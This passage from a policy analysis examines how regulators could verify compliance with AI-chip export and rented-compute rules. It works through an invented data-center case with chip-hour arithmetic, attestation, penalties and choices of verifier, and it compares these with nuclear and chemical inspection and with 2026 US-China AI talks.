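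When a mismatch could be either an error or cheating, Baker and colleagues recommend first asking for clarification, then investigating the site more closely, and temporarily shutting down the cluster only in extreme cases.

### Where the accounting breaks down

Because developers can increasingly split a training run over many small sites, Scher and Thiergart conclude that sites with a few hundred or a few thousand chips may need monitoring. This would extend monitoring to many universities and ordinary companies. Several owners could also pool their chips, so Shavit suggests that an international verifier treat all of them as one large owner, which requires far more inspections.

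Accounting built around training runs also misses much of what companies now do to improve and use AI. Suppose the 2,000 missing H100s run a finished model with 50 billion active parameters, at 10% of their peak speed. Each token takes about 10^11 operations, so the chips produce about 2 million tokens per second, enough for 40,000 copies of the model working at 50 tokens per second each. Those copies could be doing AI research or generating training data for the next model, but none of their compute would count as training. Running models also needs much less communication between chips than training does, so the work is easier to spread out. If a model's weights leak, people can run copies on consumer hardware, which none of these schemes is designed to monitor.

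Old chips may be the largest gap at the start. Many lack the security features that Shavit's scheme needs, and governments may be unable to find these chips. Shavit concludes that they set a minimum size for the runs a verifier can detect. That minimum could be high. Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. If these were all H100s and worked together, they could perform 10^25 FLOP in about two days and 10^26 in three weeks, though they probably belong to many owners who would struggle to combine them. A treaty that included China could also bring many of them onto the registry, since Beijing is much better placed than Washington to find them.

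## A compliance check from start to finish

Kenari and Plumtree are invented companies. Kenari runs a data center in Johor, Malaysia. On 1 January 2027 it starts renting 600 H100s to Plumtree, an online shop in Singapore whose parent company is in Hangzhou. On 1 April it rents Plumtree another 300 at a second site nearby. Kenari owned all these chips before the November 2026 rule, so the only question is whether it needs a licence to rent them to Plumtree. In May, an official at the Bureau of Industry and Security asks Kenari to account for April.

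Kenari makes three claims in reply:

- Plumtree can use no more than 12 million TPP.
- Plumtree did not perform a training run of 10^25 FLOP in April.
- Plumtree uses the chips only for a commercial recommender system.

Kenari needs no licence if either the first or the third claim is true. The rule doesn't limit the size of a training run, but officials could add such a limit as a licence condition.

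### Counting the chips

The capacity claim needs only a small bundle: the chips' identities and certificates, the rental contracts, Plumtree's ownership records and a description of the network. Before April, Plumtree had

600 × 15,840 = 9,504,000 TPP

and with the second site it has

900 × 15,840 = 14,256,000 TPP

The first figure is below the threshold and the second is above it, so the claim depends on whether the two sites count as linked. Kenari says they are separate businesses. The official finds that Plumtree submits all its jobs through one account, that Kenari's software sends each job to whichever site has free chips, and that the sites copy Plumtree's data to each other every night. That is enough to count them as linked. Kenari would have had a better argument if Plumtree had used separate accounts with no private connection between the sites.

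The first claim is therefore false. Kenari could get back under the threshold by withdrawing 143 chips, because the remaining 757 H100s would have a TPP of 11,990,880. But that wouldn't change what Kenari provided in April.

### What chip-hours can rule out

April has 720 hours, so 900 chips can work for at most 648,000 chip-hours. At full theoretical speed with 16-bit numbers, they perform

648,000 × 3,600 × (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

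With 8-bit numbers the maximum is 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Nvidia also advertises a mode that doubles the speed again by skipping some of the zeros in a matrix, which would raise the maximum to 9.2 × 10^24. These chips therefore can't have performed 10^25 FLOP in April, whatever software they ran.

The official can do this from the number of chips alone, without Kenari's bills, because no chip can run for more than 720 hours in a month. Kenari could defeat the calculation only by hiding more chips.

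However, a training run can start before the month being checked. From 1 January to 30 April, Plumtree had 1,944,000 chip-hours, enough for up to 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP with 16-bit numbers or 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP with 8-bit numbers. From 5 April, the chip-hour total could no longer rule out an 8-bit run of 10^25 FLOP. To finish such a run by the end of April, Plumtree would have had to average 72% of the chips' 8-bit peak for four months, which is very unlikely because 40% is usual. An official who wants certainty would need a report from the training software, and a licence condition should cover the whole run instead of a calendar month.

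### Proving that the chips ran a recommender

Whether Kenari needed a licence now depends on the recommender claim, and the number of chips is no evidence for or against it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that power meters and network monitors can't verify the computation itself, so they would help only a little.

Attestation is the most practical evidence. Plumtree could show its recommender's code to a reviewer whom both sides accept, and Kenari's servers would then attest that they had started the approved software image. The image must refuse to load other programs, because if Plumtree's engineers could log in and run what they liked, the hash would still be correct but wouldn't show what work the servers had done.

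The reviewer also needs a usable definition of a recommender. A program that takes shoppers' past purchases and returns a list of product numbers clearly qualifies. A chatbot that discusses shoes with customers and then suggests a pair is harder to classify, and online shops increasingly offer both. The two can use the same kind of neural network, so a definition based on what the program may output would be easier to check than one based on its design.

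A zero-knowledge proof could show that a recommendation came from the committed model. At FlashProve's overhead of 72 to 94 times, proving every recommendation would be impractical, but proving one in 10,000 would add less than 1% to the computing. Someone would first have to build a prover for recommenders, since FlashProve is for language models. Even then, the proofs would show only that Plumtree ran a recommender, not that it ran nothing else that needed a licence, as the exemption requires.

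The official therefore has to account for the hours as well. Suppose the approved program explains 500,000 of April's 648,000 chip-hours. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the chips could have done this much in the rest:

148,000 × 3,600 × 0.4 × (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP

That is enough to train a language model with 7 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. Idle time and failed jobs may also account for the hours, but Plumtree has to show this.

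It may be easier for Kenari to reserve 143 chips for the recommender and let Plumtree use the other 757 for anything, because only the 143 would then need workload evidence. This works only if the Bureau leaves the reserved chips out of the 12 million TPP, so Kenari should ask the Bureau before relying on it.

In May, Kenari has none of this evidence. It has a letter from Plumtree saying that the chips run a recommender.

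### The decision

The official finds the capacity claim false, the claim about April's training true and the recommender claim unproven. Kenari must withdraw 143 chips within a few days. It then has 30 days to send workload evidence. To restore the chips without relying on the exemption, it can apply for a licence. If the evidence shows that all of April's work was exempt, Kenari broke no rule. Otherwise, from 1 April until it withdrew the chips, it provided too much computing without a licence.

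The official shouldn't call Kenari a violator yet, because a missing proof is different from a proven breach. Four findings are possible, and each calls for its own response:

| Finding | Example at Kenari | First response | If the problem continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed proof | Three servers report a software hash that isn't on the approved list | Send a new challenge, preserve the disks and ask for an explanation | Inspect the servers and suspend their exemption |
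| Missing proof | The second site sends no software reports | Allow one short extension if Kenari gives a reason | Treat the site's chips as if they could be running anything |
| Hardware fault | One chip gives a wrong result that other chips don't reproduce | Remove and test the chip, and record the fault | Investigate if faults are more frequent than normal |
| Proven breach | Job records and saved files show language-model training on all 900 chips | Stop the unlicensed access and preserve the evidence | Impose a penalty that reflects the scale, duration and intent |

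Operators must never face milder consequences for a missing proof than for a failed one, but a missing proof shouldn't count as an admission of a violation either. If the second site's reports never arrive, the official can assume the worst that its 300 chips could have done, which is a bounded amount.

Penalties should start small. A company that miscounted linked sites and corrected the mistake might only have to file extra reports for a year. For serious cases, the penalties the Bureau of Industry and Security names include temporary export bans and placement on the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies that American suppliers need a licence to serve. The Bureau may also downgrade a country's status under the export controls if that country tolerates evasion. Downgrading Malaysia would hurt every data center there for what one of them did, so it makes sense only if Malaysia refuses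 to act.

### False alarms, deadlines and appeals

If each of the 900 chips sends a software report every day, the official receives 27,000 reports in April. Suppose one in a thousand fails for a harmless reason, such as new firmware that isn't yet on the list of expected values. An honest data center would then have 27 failures a month. Failures scattered across the building are probably harmless, but the same 27 chips failing every night would need an explanation. By Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' estimate, 648,000 chip-hours would also produce between 6 and 65 silent arithmetic errors.

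Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when few data centers break the rule. Suppose a regulator checks 1,000 data centers, ten of which are breaking it. The check catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 2% of the 990 compliant ones, or about 20. About two-thirds of the flagged data centers are then compliant. If the regulator repeats the check on the flagged data centers, about eight of the violators fail again and probably none of the compliant ones do. This works only if the second check is independent of the first. An error in the approved software list would make the same compliant data center fail twice, so a different team should do the second check with its own tools.

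The deadline for an answer should depend on what the chips could do in the meantime:

longest safe delay = compute still allowed ÷ top speed of the chips

Starting from zero, 900 H100s at full 8-bit speed need 65 days to perform 10^25 FLOP and 6.5 days for 10^24. A 30-day deadline is therefore short enough for the higher limit but far too long for the lower one. The IAEA similarly aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, but allows a year for low-enriched uranium, which would take much longer to turn into a weapon.

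Monthly reporting would not be unusual in this industry. American companies must already file monthly reports to keep their exemption from the new licence for chips sent to Malaysia (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

Kenari might appeal the chip count or the legal finding that its sites are linked. A second laboratory can settle a dispute over the count in days, but a legal dispute needs a court or a legal panel and may take months. Temporary measures should therefore cover only the excess chips. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, withdrawing those 143 chips for 30 days would cost Kenari about $206,000, while shutting down all 900 would cost about $1.3 million. The smaller loss would also be easier to compensate if Kenari wins.

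The current American system is weak on appeals. A company can ask to come off the Entity List, but the same committee of government departments that adds companies to the list decides the request. A fairer system would send appeals to people who had no part in the first decision. They would need clearance to see secret evidence, because an official who relied on intelligence couldn't show it to Kenari.

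### Choosing a verifier

The Bureau ran this check because the rule is American, but other bodies could do all or part of the work:

| Verifier | What it could contribute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| National licensing agency | Sales records, and the power to refuse future chips | Needs the host country's help abroad and is open to political pressure |
| EU AI Office | The power to examine developers and models on the European market | No general authority over who rents chips |
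| Accredited private auditors | Frequent site visits and specialist staff | May want to please the companies that pay them |
| US-China body | Evidence that both rivals have checked | Either side could block a finding, and Malaysia would have no vote |
| International agency | One set of rules for all members | Needs a treaty, a budget and years of preparation |

A national agency can act soonest, but its decisions may depend on more than the evidence. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Goujon and Reynolds describe reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Bureau, and that the department delayed blacklisting the company for months. It put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on the Entity List on 23 November, after the scandal became public. If the reports are true, a lack of technical evidence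 didn't cause the delay, so a better attestation bundle wouldn't have prevented it.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models. It could ask Plumtree for its training records if Plumtree offered such a model in Europe, but it would have little reason to examine a recommender in Johor.

Private auditors are the most promising choice for the visit. The January 2026 chip rule already relies on private laboratories, and the law firm Pillsbury notes that no company based in China or another embargoed country may control them. Auditors from a similar list could count Kenari's chips and review Plumtree's code. The regulator should assign the auditor and set the fee, so that Kenari can't choose a lenient one. Plumtree would probably rather show its code to an auditor in Singapore than send it to Washington. In a treaty, China would want the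 same protection against American-controlled auditors, and few firms would satisfy both governments.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board, whose members write independently of the UN, proposes that developers notify their government or an international body before a large training run. The cloud provider would confirm the notification before granting access to the chips. Under this system, Kenari would have had to stop and check in March, before it connected the second site. The board cites two precedents: airlines check passenger lists, and banks check customers' identities. It considers the reporting system technically feasible but expects political difficulties.

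It found no such agreement about verification built into chips. The experts' estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars for production at scale to impossibility, so the Board suggests starting with cryptographic audit trails, self-reporting or both.

### Lessons from nuclear and chemical inspection

The IAEA relies on governments to collect declarations from their own companies and pass them on, and its inspectors then check the declarations. The US Commerce Department, which licenses AI chips, also handles forms for reporting nuclear-related activities to an international agency, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026). A compute agency could divide the work the same way. Malaysia would keep the register of chips and tenants, and international inspectors would visit a sample of sites, including Kenari's.

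Nuclear inspectors have two advantages that compute inspectors would lack. Uranium and plutonium leave physical traces that inspectors can find in dust, while a finished computation may leave nothing. A country can also send a model's weights abroad over a network, which it can't do with enriched uranium.

Enforcement would also be a problem. If the IAEA's board finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports this to the UN Security Council. The United States and China, the two countries whose compliance with a compute treaty would matter most, each have a veto there.

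The Chemical Weapons Convention is closer to Kenari's problem because it covers private companies that have trade secrets. It lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member country. No country used this right in the convention's first quarter-century, perhaps because a false accusation would be embarrassing and a correct one might provoke retaliation. An AI agreement should therefore rely on routine and random visits, which don't require one country to accuse another.

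During a challenge inspection, the host may protect its secrets by covering equipment, limiting inspectors to rooms chosen at random and logging off computers. Logging off computers works in a chemical plant, where inspectors mainly want to see the tanks and pipes. In a data center, it would stop the work they had come to check. The computers would need to stay on, and inspectors would need to get answers to agreed questions from them, which attestations and zero-knowledge proofs are meant to provide.

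### What the United States and China agreed in autumn 2026

A joint verification body would need an agreement to verify, and the U.S. and China haven't made one. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments held their first dialogue on AI shortly before the September summit in Washington. The summit produced a plan for further talks. The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

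Accounts differ on how firm the other result was. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported an agreement to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) described only an agreement to discuss a way to notify each other of incidents, and quoted the US trade representative as saying there were "no specific new AI developments". The White House also said the two sides would call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

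Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule on rented compute took effect. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The American government said both leaders wanted humans to take part in any military decision made with AI. Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

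None of the announced terms limits compute, requires either country to declare its chips or lets inspectors into a data center. Chip-hours and training totals couldn't verify the military promise in any case, because they don't show whether a person approved a decision. Each government chooses what to report through an incident channel, so the channel doesn't verify compliance. If a check fails, though, one side could use the channel to ask the other for an explanation before making a public accusation.

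The dispute over chips makes cooperation on verification harder. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, together with an end to H200 licences, would double the gap between American and Chinese compute in 2027, from sixfold to twelvefold. The Chinese government therefore has little reason to help the American government check a company like Plumtree. Under the more conciliatory policy that Rhodium considers, Chinese companies would rent American chips from large American cloud companies. The American government could then supervise the cloud provider directly, but Plumtree would have to trust an American company with its code and data.
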